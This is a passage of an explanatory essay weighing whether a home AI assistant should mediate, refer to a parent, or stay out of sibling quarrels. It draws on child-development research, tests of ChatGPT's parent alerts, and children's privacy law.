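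The study therefore shows that young children can respond well to a few short prompts from a robot, at least once and with an adult nearby. It doesn't show that a machine could tell a conflict from a noisy game or choose a good moment to speak. Shen and colleagues concluded that a key function of a robot mediator is to flag a conflict as it starts, but in their experiment a person did this.

Leo's speaker would have trouble copying it. A smart speaker normally responds when someone addresses it, so it would join the argument only once a child was frustrated enough to ask. To catch the first few seconds, it would have to monitor the kitchen all the time, which many parents would reasonably refuse.

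It may be better to copy the length of the robot's prompts. Most sibling quarrels are too short for all four stages. An assistant could begin with one question, such as "Can you each say what you want?", and go further only if the children are still stuck. It could save the longer procedure for quarrels that keep recurring, and use it when nobody is shouting.

### Children who practise on robots

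An assistant could also let children mediate. Many American schools train pupils to help their classmates resolve conflicts. Siddiqui and Ross cite a survey of families whose children had taken such training. Parents and children thought that siblings fought less often and less intensely at home afterwards.

Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026; first presented in 2025) tested a version of this with robots in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*. They recruited 18 pupils from a small primary school, but two declined to take part. The researchers excluded four more because one session had a technical failure, two pupils had used an earlier script, and the only third-grader had struggled to read the words. This left 12 children aged 9 to 11.

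Each child mediated between two characters, Nova and Dali, who had fallen out because Nova was playing with someone who had always been mean to Dali. For six children, the characters were small crochet-covered robots that moved as they spoke. The other six heard the same voices and saw pictures on a tablet. The child read the mediator's lines aloud and sometimes had to choose a missing word. In one line about respect, for example, the choices for what the characters should not do to each other were "interrupt", "listen to" and "wrestle".

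All 12 children wrote positive comments, and one said that classmates often argue and "don't know how to handle it". But scores on a five-question quiz about mediation rose by an average of only 0.2 questions in both the robot group and the tablet group, so neither method taught the children much.

The researchers also asked the children to rate their own behaviour from 1 to 4 before and after the session. The average rating fell by 0.5 in the robot group and rose by 0.11 in the tablet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The robot group started with higher ratings, so part of its fall could just be a return towards the average. Shrestha and colleagues also found some strong correlations between personality and performance in the robot group. For instance, more agreeable children needed fewer attempts at one question. But the researchers tested many correlations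 with only six children in each group, so a few would probably look strong by chance.

With so few children and a single session of about half an hour, the study could have missed a real benefit. Slow readers also found the script difficult, a problem a home assistant could avoid by making the activity spoken. Near the end of the story, the correct answer was that Nova and Dali should stop being friends but stay respectful. That may be sensible advice for two classmates, but a home assistant would be helping children like Maya and Leo, who will keep living together.

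It seems a machine can help teach children about empathy without claiming to have feelings. University of Chicago researchers tried robots in a Chicago fourth-grade classroom, in lessons about empathy, conflict and problem-solving. The university's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend* reports that robots that spoke plainly, without invented emotions or backstories, could effectively supplement classroom teaching. The robots were used in lessons rather than live quarrels, but the finding suggests that an assistant can ask one child how the other feels without claiming to be sad about the argument.

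### What a parent has and a speaker lacks

The strongest results come from parents, who bring much more to a quarrel than a list of questions. Leo's father knows that Leo gets tearful when he is hungry and that Maya promised him the tablet yesterday. He may also know that the quarrel is really about a birthday party. A parent could tell an assistant some of this, but few would think to mention the party.

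Human mediators rely on knowing about people's past dealings and differences in power. Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2023), in *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?*, studied 25 video clips of groups from films and real life. They suggest that a mediator can use this knowledge to predict or prevent a conflict and to adjust how to intervene. In some of the clips, the mediator let the argument run, kept bystanders out of it and talked it over with everyone afterwards. A machine that treated every raised voice as a problem would interrupt arguments that a human mediator might let run.

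A parent can also enforce the agreement. Enforcement matters less for an agreement than for a ruling, since children have more reason to keep a promise they chose to make. But if Leo keeps building his zoo when the timer rings, an assistant can only remind him, unless the parents have given it the ability to end his turn on the tablet. With that power, it would start to look more like a judge than a mediator, even if it only carried out what the children had agreed.

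A speaker also cannot separate two children. In the clips, mediators calmed heated arguments by standing between people to block their eye contact. A speaker can suggest a break or try gentler methods that Weisswange and colleagues list, such as playing music or changing the lighting. They also mention telling a joke, which is riskier. In a study that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe, people watched videos of a robot or a human using humour to calm a conflict between roommates. Viewers found most of the humour less appropriate from the robot, although they did not mind when it made fun of itself.

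An assistant has time to mediate even when a parent is busy cooking dinner. In the trial by Siddiqui and Ross, 43% of the mothers already had some experience of mediation, but mothers without the training rarely used it at home. Siddiqui and Ross suggest that these mothers may not have thought to use it with children, or may have been too busy. Mothers who did use it said that it helped them stay calm. An assistant could also remember the steps every time.

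There is a little evidence from adults that people will accept a machine in this role. Weisswange and colleagues describe an experiment by Druckman and colleagues, who compared a remotely operated robot with a human and a screen-based system as mediators of a meeting about splitting up a company. The robot had a positive effect on the number and type of agreements, and participants were more satisfied with the outcome. But those adults had come to negotiate, whereas Leo wanted the speaker to say that the tablet was his, and a child in that mood may not want to be asked how his sister feels. He may listen to his mother's questions mainly because they come from his mother. The family trials can't rule this out, because none of them compared a parent with a stranger or a machine using the same procedure.

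The robot that Gillet, van den Bos and Leite describe in *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children* makes some of these judgements itself. It assessed how well a group was collaborating and acted on its assessment. They tested it with 39 children, 13 of whom had arrived in Sweden within the previous two years. Its purpose was to bring newcomers into the group, so it did not have to work out who had taken what from whom. To mediate a quarrel without an operator, a robot would also have to cope with what Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz call the "messiness of natural dialogue", and move on to the next step at the right time. They think a set protocol makes this easier because the robot can script more of its side of the conversation. Language models have made the unscripted part easier since they wrote that in 2020, but a robot that can reply to anything a child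 says may still misjudge when to speak.

None of these studies tested an autonomous mediator with siblings at home. The closest thing families have used is probably Kids Court, which ran without an operator and made each child listen to the other, but then announced a verdict.

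## The case for handing the dispute to a parent

Maya and Leo's father is only upstairs. He knows the children and can enforce a decision. He also has the authority to decide whether homework counts as a turn on the tablet, even if the family has never settled that question before.

He is also responsible for the children. If he gets it wrong, Maya can complain to him tomorrow or years from now, and he has to live with the result. Nobody in the house is responsible in that way for a smart speaker's bad ruling.

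Handing the dispute to a parent also demands less of the assistant. It would need to know what happened before making a ruling, and mediating would mean keeping two annoyed children talking. To hand the dispute over, it only has to recognise that it shouldn't settle it. The parent can still decide the matter, help the children agree, as parents trained in mediation do, or tell them to work it out. The parent can also see the children's faces before choosing, and may learn more from them than from anything the children say.

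### Asking, calling and reporting

An assistant can involve a parent in three ways, and they have very different effects on the children.

The AI can tell Leo to ask his father. Leo then decides whether to go and what to say, and he can still drop the matter on the way. His father hears about the quarrel in Leo's own words. Leo's account may be slanted, but his father is used to that and can ask Maya for her side.

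The AI can call the father into the room by phoning him or playing a message on a speaker upstairs. This interrupts him and takes the choice away from the children, so a dispute over fifteen minutes of screen time isn't a good enough reason to do it. But both children can speak to him when he arrives. The message only has to be "Leo and Maya need you in the kitchen."

The AI can also send the parent a report, such as a notification or a summary of what the children said. The parent might read it during the quarrel or hours later, with neither child there to correct it. A careless summary could easily turn "Leo said that Maya hit him" into "Maya hit Leo".

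In the dispute over the tablet, it is enough for the AI to tell Leo to ask a parent. Research on what families want from AI is mostly about reports to parents, and mostly about dangers more serious than a tablet.

### What 13 families imagined

In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) worked with 13 pairs in the United States, each made up of a parent and a child aged 13 to 15. They interviewed each parent and child separately for 20 minutes. A week later, each pair returned for a two-hour session to design AI helpers for their own household.

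One 15-year-old girl imagined an assistant that would look back over her past arguments with her brother and remind her how she had dealt with them. She thought it could offer objective suggestions so that her father would not have to take sides, which is nearly the opposite of handing the dispute to him. In another family, a father and his 13-year-old daughter wanted a record of who had done which chores, to avoid arguments about whose turn it was. Such a record could also help a parent who has to settle the argument.

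The first girl's father ultimately wanted to talk with his daughter directly, "not through the AI". He was speaking about safety issues, such as online harassment, but his reason also applies to her quarrels with her brother. A parent who only hears about a child's troubles from a machine may know more about them but talk to the child less. His daughter already complained that his email left him little time for the family.

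Wen and colleagues propose rules for when an assistant should tell a parent something that a teenager has told it in confidence:

1. Parents set the threshold in advance. A mention of self-harm would be over it.
2. When a conversation crosses the threshold, the assistant explains to the teenager why a parent has to know.
3. It helps the teenager prepare to raise the subject, and waits for an agreed period.
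4. If the teenager still hasn't spoken, the assistant tells the parent and lets the teenager know that it is doing so.

If someone is in immediate danger, the assistant tells the parent directly. Otherwise, what a teenager says in confidence stays private.

With younger children, the AI could wait about as long as it takes to climb the stairs. It could say, "I think your dad should know about this. Do you want to tell him, or shall I call him?" This would follow the same order and give Leo the chance to speak first.

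These families were imagining future systems that none of them had lived with. Only one child per family took part, so nobody asked the brother whether he wanted an assistant that kept a history of his arguments. The families were also mostly well off. None brought a child of Leo's age, and a teenager's wish for privacy is a poor guide to what a six-year-old needs.

### What 24 parents wanted to know

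Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them up to 12 exchanges between a child and a chatbot, each with one question and one reply. A language model wrote the exchanges. The researchers chose them from a larger set that four other parents had rated, keeping those that seemed realistic and whose ratings of concern differed widely.

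None of the exchanges involved siblings. In the closest one, a child asked the chatbot for "a really mean roast" to use on someone at school. The chatbot discouraged cruelty and offered a gentle joke instead. One parent who saw the exchange was mainly worried about the child and wanted to know why anyone would ask for that.

Twenty of the 24 parents worried at some point that a child might have harmful intentions, regardless of the chatbot's reply. Thirteen thought the chatbot had missed what the child meant, and fourteen wanted it to ask the child. In a quarrel, "How do I get my brother back?" could mean a water fight or a shove down the stairs. An assistant that asked one question first would refer fewer harmless cases to a parent.

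Sixteen parents wanted the chatbot to refer some matters to people. Ten mentioned parents or family, and seven mentioned other support. One suggested that it send the child to "a parent or trusted older sibling", which is good advice unless the older sibling is part of the dispute.

Driscoll and colleagues also asked how parents would want to find out about such conversations:

| What parents wanted | Number of parents, out of 24 |
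|---|---|
| An alert when something worrying came up | 20 |
| A full transcript afterwards | 13 |
| A summary | 8 |
| To sit with the child during use | 1 |
| To check in from time to time during use | 1 |

Many parents chose more than one option. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. A few mentioned their children's privacy, but some of them thought safety should come first.

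The parents interviewed had just read a dozen troubling exchanges, so they may well have wanted more reports than they normally would. Only four of them had a child aged 6 to 8, and the researchers did not ask any children. Driscoll and colleagues recommend giving parents less access than most of the interviewees asked for. Children would have privacy by default, and parents would have to give a purpose and a time limit for looking further. An alert might lead to a short talk with the child, and the parent would go back to seeing less once the problem was over.

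### Do alerts reach parents?

OpenAI already sends reports of this kind. A parent can link an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account and receive a notification in a few high-risk situations. According to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026), the company added another case in July 2026 and would notify parents with linked accounts if their child had broken its rules on violence.

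The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested the alerts from October 13 to 16, 2026, and published the results in a report, *Safety Not Found*. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the test in detail. The researchers set up four teen accounts, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, all giving the user's age as 13. They linked each to a parent account, waited at least a day, and then used each teen account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

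The British and Irish parent accounts each received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish account received another later. The American and Canadian accounts received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the three alerts concerned eating disorders.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". This sounds worse than two accounts out of four, but both can be true if the group counted conversations rather than accounts.

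The Youth AI Safety Institute had found similar problems shortly before. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) adds that some of these conversations lasted an hour. The institute received four alerts in its wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

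OpenAI disputes the institute's findings. It told reporters that much of the testing took place before its family controls fully launched, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It also said linking two accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

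The delay in linking can't explain why two accounts in the October test produced no warning, since those researchers had waited at least a day. The institute's theory that alerts depend on weeks of history doesn't fit well either, because two accounts that seem to have been new produced a warning within minutes. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell why some accounts produced warnings and others didn't. Brinsa says software looks for signs of danger, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent, who gets a warning but not the conversation.

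In an earlier test, Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late, by which time most sibling quarrels would be over.

In all these tests, adults posing as teenagers typed about crises, so the tests don't measure how well a smart speaker would spot a frightened six-year-old. But typed statements about self-harm are probably easier to recognise than a scuffle in a noisy kitchen, so parents have little reason to rely on a device to notice one. For now, it is safest for parents to infer nothing from an assistant's silence.

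### When the parent is busy or away

Leo's father might be asleep after a night shift, on a work call or holding a baby. At the rate of quarrelling Kramer and colleagues recorded, an assistant that called a parent for one quarrel in five would interrupt them about every hour and a half, and most parents would soon turn it off.

The assistant can avoid most of this by calling a parent only when somebody may be in danger. It can also save other questions for later. If the children disagree about whether homework counts as a turn, they could ask their father at dinner, when he has time to think, and the family would then have a rule for next time. The assistant would still have to deal with the half hour before dinner, and could suggest that the children split the time until they can ask.

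Telling children to ask their dad doesn't help if he is on a plane. Parents could name a second adult when they set up the device, such as a grandparent, a neighbour or the babysitter. If no adult can be reached and nobody is at risk, handing over the dispute has failed. An assistant that keeps repeating the advice is in effect staying out of the dispute, and Maya will probably keep the tablet.

Handing disputes to a parent works worst in the homes where children get the least help with their quarrels, which seriously limits the case for it. A device that can only send children to a parent adds very little in those homes.

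### Does it turn the device into an informer?

Children might stop confiding in an assistant that reports them. Some teenagers in the study by Wen and colleagues liked AI because it would not judge them. One parent in the study by Driscoll and colleagues suspected that a child would ask a chatbot about starting a fire only because the child expected it not to tell anyone. If an assistant reported everything, children would probably tell it less, so it would have less to report when it mattered.

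Tattling means telling a parent about a brother's or sister's misbehaviour. Ross and den Bak-Lammers (1998), in *Consistency and Change in Children's Tattling on Their Siblings*, studied it in 40 families, first when the children were about two and four and again two years later. Children were especially likely to report physical aggression and property damage, and parents rarely told them off for reporting. These parents mostly seem to have treated tattling as useful information, although adults often say they dislike it.

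When Leo asks the speaker to make Maya stop hitting him, the assistant shouldn't dismiss him as a tattletale. Young children normally take a serious complaint to an adult, and Leo has taken his to a machine instead. Sending him to his father gets the complaint to someone who would usually hear it.

When Leo tells on his sister, he wants something to change, he has to say it to his father's face, and Maya can answer back. A speaker's weekly list of who shouted at whom isn't prompted by a complaint, and it would include things that neither child thought worth mentioning. Ross and den Bak-Lammers watched children talk to parents, so their findings support helping a child to tell, but not a device that tells without being asked.

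Parents might still want some reports, for instance if they already worry that one child is hurting the other. They should then tell both children what the device will pass on. A nine-year-old who discovers the reporting by accident will have good reason to feel spied on, and will probably learn to quarrel where the device can't hear.

### When a quarrel needs an adult at once

An assistant should call an adult immediately if a child is injured, can't breathe properly, can't get away or says they are afraid of being hurt. It should do the same if there is a weapon or dangerous object, a threat that a child seems to mean, or any sexual touching. It need only ask one short question, such as "Are you hurt?", before saying "Move away from her if you can. I'm calling your dad." If no adult answers and the danger continues, the child needs the emergency services. Parents should check in advance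 whether their speaker can call the emergency services, since many can't.

*Association of Sibling Aggression With Child and Adolescent Mental Health* (Tucker, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2013) used interviews about roughly 3,600 American children and teenagers, and found that those whose siblings had attacked them, damaged their things or humiliated them in the past year had worse mental health, even if the aggression was mild. The study can't show that the aggression was the cause, and a single shove is not an emergency, but the finding is a reason not to dismiss a complaint just because nobody is visibly injured.

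Bullying is harder to notice because it is a pattern in which one child repeatedly hurts or humiliates another who can't easily fight back. Bowes, Wolke and colleagues (2014), in *Sibling Bullying and Risk of Depression, Anxiety, and Self-Harm*, asked British 12-year-olds about bullying by siblings and followed them up at 18. Those who had been bullied several times a week were about twice as likely to report depression or self-harm as those who had not. Because the study followed real siblings over six years, it is some of the better evidence that adults should step in early.

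A device that listens for shouting would often misjudge which disputes need a parent. Two well-matched children can scream at each other over a board game and be friends again by bedtime, while a child who is afraid of an older brother may go quiet. Better signs are that the same child keeps asking for help, that the same child always gets hurt, or that a child has started to avoid a room. An assistant with a memory might notice the repeated requests for help. It could then say, "You've told me this a few times now. I think your mum or dad should know," and help the child tell them. The gradual disclosure that Wen and colleagues describe would suit this situation, with a wait of hours rather than weeks.

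### When the parent is the danger

All of this holds only if the parent is safe. If Leo says that his father hits him with a belt, "ask your dad" is terrible advice, and a notification to his father's phone could get Leo hurt.

The rules that Wen and colleagues propose have a gap here, because parents both set the threshold for disclosure and receive the disclosures. OpenAI's identity checks have a similar limit. They can help confirm that an adult is the child's parent, but a violent parent would pass them.

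An assistant should therefore not contact the adult a child has accused of hurting them. It can tell the child that they aren't to blame, ask whether they are in danger right now, and help them reach someone else, such as the other parent if that parent is safe, a grandparent, a teacher, or a helpline like Childline in Britain or Childhelp in the United States. One parent Driscoll and colleagues interviewed suggested helplines and school counsellors for children who hesitate to approach their parents. If the danger is immediate, the child should call the emergency services.

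It also shouldn't promise to keep the conversation secret. Many products for children let parents read or listen to past conversations, so the father with the belt may be able to find this one. Companies could keep disclosures of abuse out of the record that parents see, and have trained people review them, as OpenAI does before it alerts a parent. Calling the police on every family in which a child says "Dad's going to kill me" about a broken vase would do a lot of harm, but companies should decide in advance what the reviewers will do, and parents and children should be able to find out what that is.

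### The law on recordings and consent

In the United States, the main law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. COPPA covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from one. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, so the company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it.

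An exception for simple voice requests lets a company use a recording without consent to answer what a child has asked, if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording for nothing else, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately. The exception could cover answering "Whose turn is it?" but would not cover keeping the recording to build a history of the children's quarrels or sending it to a parent. In 2025 the commission also added voiceprints, which a device might use to tell Leo from Maya, to the rule's list of personal information.

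COPPA gives parents the right to review what a company has collected from their child and to have it deleted. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a government complaint that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

In the European Union, if a company offers an online service directly to children and relies on consent to handle their data, it needs a parent's consent for those under 16, although countries may lower the age to as low as 13. Britain uses 13. These rules largely exempt a family's purely private use of a device, but they still cover the company's use of the data.

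Suppose Leo's friend Noah, who is seven, comes to play and joins the argument. Leo's father has agreed to the recording of his own children, but his consent does not cover Noah under COPPA because he is not Noah's parent or guardian. The duty to get consent falls on the company, which may not know Noah is there, and the rule has no special procedure for guests. The exception for simple requests might cover a question Noah asks, but it is much harder to see how it would cover storing the whole quarrel.

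State recording laws can also apply. Federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, but California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. Courts have not settled how this applies to a smart speaker that records seven-year-olds talking nearby. The simplest precaution is for Leo's father to mute the microphone while Noah is there, or to ask Noah's mother for permission when she drops him off.

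## The case for staying out

If the speaker stays out, Leo has to deal with Maya himself. He can offer her a trade, wait, beg, or sulk until she feels bad. Maya may discover that a brother who never got his turn won't play with her after dinner. Both are practising arguing, judging when to give in, and making up afterwards. If they do it badly, they can try again, since they will still be living together tomorrow.

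Any third party may take away some of the children's practice at settling disputes. A judge decides for them, and even a mediator asks each child what they want, so the children don't have to ask each other.

Kramer and colleagues review research suggesting that quarrels can teach children to put up with bad feelings, understand the family's rules and notice that other people think differently. These benefits come from quarrels that stay on one issue, don't get too heated and include some attempt to settle the matter. Young siblings' quarrels often don't meet these conditions. In one study they cite, five-year-olds and their younger siblings mostly traded claims and counterclaims and seldom explained themselves or compromised. In another, young siblings often just walked away from each other.

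Some researchers therefore use the practice argument to support stepping in. *Parental non-involvement strategy for handling sibling conflict on social avoidance*, a study of migrant children, argues that children whose parents stay out miss chances to learn how to manage a conflict, which may make the next one worse. The mediation trials partly support this view, since children whose parents mediated talked to each other differently afterwards. But even if children need to be shown how to settle a quarrel, they may still need to settle many on their own.

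### Advice to leave siblings alone

The psychiatrist Rudolf Dreikurs suggested in 1964 that children may fight to get their parents' attention. If so, a parent who intervenes rewards them for fighting. Levi, Buskila and Gerzi recommended "benign neglect" in 1977. According to Kramer and colleagues, Adele Faber and Elaine Mazlish, who wrote the parenting guide *Siblings Without Rivalry*, also advised parents not to intervene.

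Other researchers gave different reasons for parents to stay out of sibling disputes. Bank and Kahn wrote in 1982 that parents who step in may deprive children of their "birthright of learning, on their own, to work out their problems". Brody and Stoneman added in 1987 that a child may see help for a sibling as favouritism, which predicts more conflict later. In 1988, Felson and Russo argued that parents upset the balance of power between siblings, especially when they side with the younger one.

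The point about attention applies to a smart speaker too. If it sounds interested every time Leo says Maya isn't being fair, he has a reason to keep saying it. His father would get tired of this after a few complaints, which might be good for Leo, but the speaker would keep responding the same way.

Advocates of staying out also had some evidence. Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which children were more hostile to each other when their mother was present than when she was away, and three in which quarrels lasted longer when parents intervened. In their own recordings, quarrels that parents left alone lasted 43 seconds on average, compared with 83 seconds when parents helped the children work it out and 106 seconds when they used orders, threats or distraction.

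These averages probably make staying out look better than it is. Parents rarely stepped in at once, so a quarrel that ended after ten seconds would usually have counted as one they left alone. Kramer and colleagues also point out that a short quarrel has not necessarily been resolved.

### What parents did in 88 homes

The study by Kramer and colleagues is the most useful test of the advice because it compares different kinds of response and children of different ages. Each of the 88 families had two parents and two children. The younger child was three to five years old, and the older one was two to four years older. Their average ages were just over four and almost seven. Nearly all the families were white, and most of the parents were well educated.

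Researchers visited each home three times, about a week apart. The first visit only let the family get used to the microphones. On each of the other two, a different parent listened in, so neither could leave it to the other to step in. The parents thought the study was about how siblings play. A research assistant stayed with the listening parent to check that they were paying attention, so a parent who did nothing had almost certainly heard the quarrel.

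The researchers set physical fights aside because there were so few, and sorted parents' responses to the other quarrels into three strategies:

- passive non-intervention, which means ignoring the quarrel;
- child-centred strategies, such as helping the children find a solution or talk about their feelings;
- parental control, such as threats, orders to stop or a distraction.

Mothers ignored about 45% of the quarrels and fathers about 56%. Other observers rated the children's warmth and involvement ("closeness" in the table) and their hostility, bossiness and rivalry ("friction") over the whole session. The researchers then divided the pairs into 43 younger and 45 older, according to whether the older child had reached about seven.

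| What the parent did more often | Younger pairs (3 to 7) | Older pairs (4½ to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored quarrels | More friction with either parent, but also more closeness with mothers | More closeness with mothers |
| Helped the children work it out | More friction with either parent | Less closeness with mothers |
| Used control | No clear link | Less closeness with mothers |

Some of these links were strong. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the link between ignoring quarrels and friction in the younger pairs was 0.62 for mothers and 0.56 for fathers. In the older pairs it was close to zero. Older pairs with more controlling mothers were less close (−0.50). Nothing fathers did was clearly linked to how the older pairs got on.

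Kramer and colleagues conclude that it may be more advisable for parents to get involved with younger pairs. Older children often know how to resolve a conflict, even if they choose not to, and may resent pressure to get along. Maya and Leo are more like the older pairs, although Leo, at six, is older than any younger sibling in the study.

*Parental Responses to School-aged Children's Sibling Conflict* (2013) surveyed 82 families whose children averaged nearly ten and just over seven. The parents said they used child-centred strategies most often. Parents may help more as children grow up, but those answering a survey may also remember themselves as more patient than recordings would show.

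Parents who ignore a quarrel may not be following anybody's advice. In *Parental Beliefs About Managing Sibling Conflict*, Perozynski and Kramer (1999) studied the same 88 families and found that parents' choices depended partly on what they felt able to do well. For instance, fathers who lacked confidence in child-centred strategies used more control. Some parents may have stayed out of quarrels because they didn't know what to say.

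### Why the links don't prove cause

Kramer and colleagues warn that the links between how mothers respond to quarrels and how siblings treat each other don't show which causes which. A mother might step in because her older children are already cold to each other, rather than making them cold by stepping in. The links therefore don't establish that ignoring young children's quarrels makes them nastier to each other, or that mothers of older children should keep out.

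Parents' general approach to raising children could also affect both how they handle quarrels and how well their children get along. *Step in or stay out?* (2000) found that parents who cared more about autonomy were less involved in their adolescents' sibling relationships. Such parents may have been encouraging independence for years, in ways that have nothing to do with quarrels. Milevsky, Schlechter and Machlev surveyed 272 high school students for *Effects of parenting style and involvement in sibling conflict on adolescent sibling relationships* and found that those with authoritative parents, who are usually warm and firm, had closer and more supportive relationships with their siblings. Authoritative parents may well handle quarrels differently too.

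Surprisingly, in the 88 homes, the younger children of mothers who ignored more quarrels were both more hostile and closer to their siblings. Part of the reason may be that two children who play together for the whole session have more chances to be kind and more chances to fight, and every fight gives their mother another chance to ignore one. Children who had more conflicts also scored higher on both closeness and friction. The researchers adjusted for the total time each pair spent quarrelling, which should have removed some of this effect but perhaps not all.

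The researchers also checked what happened immediately after each response, which is better evidence because the order of events is known. In both age groups, more conflict tended to follow when parents ignored a move in a quarrel, but not when they used child-centred strategies. This is the study's best argument against staying out, but the method may exaggerate the difference. A quarrel had to have three turns to count, so if parents ignored the first move, another was bound to follow.

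A proper test would randomly assign some parents to stay out. The mediation trials came fairly close, but they compared trained parents with parents who acted as usual, sometimes stepping in and sometimes staying out.

If parents who step in keep their children from learning to handle conflict, as the practice argument holds, those children should manage it worse when they are older, and may become more violent as a result. *Parental Intervention and Sibling Violence* (2025) examines how far the way siblings manage conflict accounts for the link between parents' intervention and violence among adolescents in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The adolescents, who averaged nearly 15, reported their parents' style of intervention themselves. A teenager who is angry with a brother may also judge the parents harshly, so these reports can't easily separate what parents did from how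 their children felt about it. Data on teenagers also can't show whether a six-year-old is ready to settle disputes without help.

### When one child is stronger

If the AI stays out of a dispute over a tablet, the child holding it keeps it. Critics say that without help the weaker child usually gives way. Markham writes in *Sibling Rivalry*, an article for parents, that most disputes end this way, and she attributes the claim to Felson's 1983 study.

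Felson gave a questionnaire to 309 college students, who thought back to junior high school and answered questions about the sibling closest to them in age. Their answers fitted his theory about things and chores better than a rival one about jealousy. He reasoned, without observing any disputes, that if parents stay out, a younger child with no one to back him up has to submit, so there are fewer fights. Because the data came from young adults remembering their early teens, they are weak evidence of how most quarrels between small children end.

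The observations of two- and four-year-olds that Kramer and colleagues cite are better evidence, because observers saw the older children dominate when parents stayed out. It is less clear how long this dominance lasts. In the 88 homes, pairs with a bigger age gap didn't quarrel more often, for longer or more intensely than other pairs, but the study did not record who won.

If Felson is right, fewer fights would be a sign that Leo had stopped asking for his turn, which is a problem for people who advise staying out. The "balance of power" that parents are said to upset can also be very lopsided, and a child who loses every time mostly learns to give in.

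The case for staying out is strongest when the children are fairly evenly matched and each of them wins sometimes. It fails when one child keeps hurting the other. The University of New Hampshire's *Recommendations for Parents on Managing Sibling Conflict and Aggression* warns that where harm is persistent and power unequal, even mediation won't work and could make things worse. An assistant that tells these children to sort it out themselves is siding with the stronger one, when the child being hurt needs an adult.

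### Do children take silence as approval?

Critics also say that children think a silent adult approves of what they are doing. Markham cites two sources for this, one of which is Siegel and Kohn's 1959 article *Permissiveness, Permission, and Aggression*. By her account, children were more aggressive when an adult within earshot did not intervene, even if the adult pretended not to notice. But Siegel and Kohn studied an adult's effect on children's play and did not focus on siblings.

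The other source is Perlman and Ross, who wrote in 1997 that children understand non-intervention as "an implicit endorsement of their behavior". Their study compared how two- and four-year-old siblings fought before and after a parent stepped in. According to Kramer and colleagues, the children used less force, cried less and reasoned more afterwards. This is good evidence that stepping in can help, but it doesn't show how the children interpreted a parent's silence. Kramer and colleagues write more cautiously that children may take silence as permission, or may not know whether the parent approves, expects them to solve the problem or is just avoiding it.

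In a related experiment, reported in *Will Adult Disapproval of Cartoon Violence Lower Children's Aggressive Play?*, Miranda and Malqued randomly assigned second and third graders to watch a violent cartoon with an adult who either disapproved of the violence or said nothing. The children who heard the disapproval played less aggressively afterwards. Because the experiment had only those two groups, it can't show whether disapproval made children less aggressive or silence made them more so.

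### Is a speaker's refusal like a parent's silence?

A parent's silence can suggest approval because the parent could have stopped the fight. If Leo's father looks up from his newspaper, sees Maya snatch the tablet and goes back to reading, Maya has reason to think she got away with it. A smart speaker probably saw nothing and couldn't have taken the tablet from her anyway. A child who understands this has no reason to take the speaker's silence as approval.

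A six-year-old may assume that a smart speaker knows who had the tablet after school, because it can name the capital of Mongolia and responds to its name from across the room. If it then declines to say, he could decide that it is on the other child's side.

A parent who overhears a quarrel from another room, as in the 88 homes, can also say nothing. But Leo has asked the speaker a question, so it has to respond. If it lights up and stays silent, he will probably think it is broken and ask again, louder. An assistant that a child has asked for help can therefore stay out only by refusing, and the wording of the refusal matters.

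### Three ways to refuse

Nobody seems to have tested how children respond to different refusals, so this comparison is an inference from the research on parents.

**"Sorry, I can't help with that."** This reply is only about the speaker. The children are unlikely to hear it as approval, because speakers say the same thing when they can't find a song. But it also sounds like a technical problem, so Leo may spend the next five minutes rephrasing the question while Maya keeps the tablet.

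**"That's for you two to work out."** This tells the children that the decision is theirs and that they can make it, which is what advocates of staying out want them to learn. Maya can also hear it as permission to carry on. Leo, who asked because working it out had failed, may think nobody is going to help him. The reply could also be untrue, if the family has a rule about whose turn it is.

**"I don't know whose turn it is, so I won't choose. See if you can find a plan you both like, with no grabbing. If you get stuck, ask your dad."** This gives an honest reason for refusing, so neither child has reason to think the speaker has taken a side. It also rules out force and tells Leo whom to ask for help. It is the longest of the three, and an angry six-year-old may only hear the last few words.

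The third refusal resembles what Kramer and colleagues call active non-intervention, in which parents tell the children they expect them to settle the matter and may say where to find help. The researchers thought this might support children who are still learning, but parents used it only eight times in all the sessions, far too few to show whether it works. Kramer and colleagues also grouped it with the child-centred strategies, so an assistant that refuses this way does a little more than stay out.

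In the example, the parent promises to be inside if the children need help. An assistant shouldn't make that promise unless it can help. If Leo comes back because Maya won't discuss it, the assistant should send him to his father instead of repeating itself, since he has already tried to talk to her.

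## What children accept as fair at different ages

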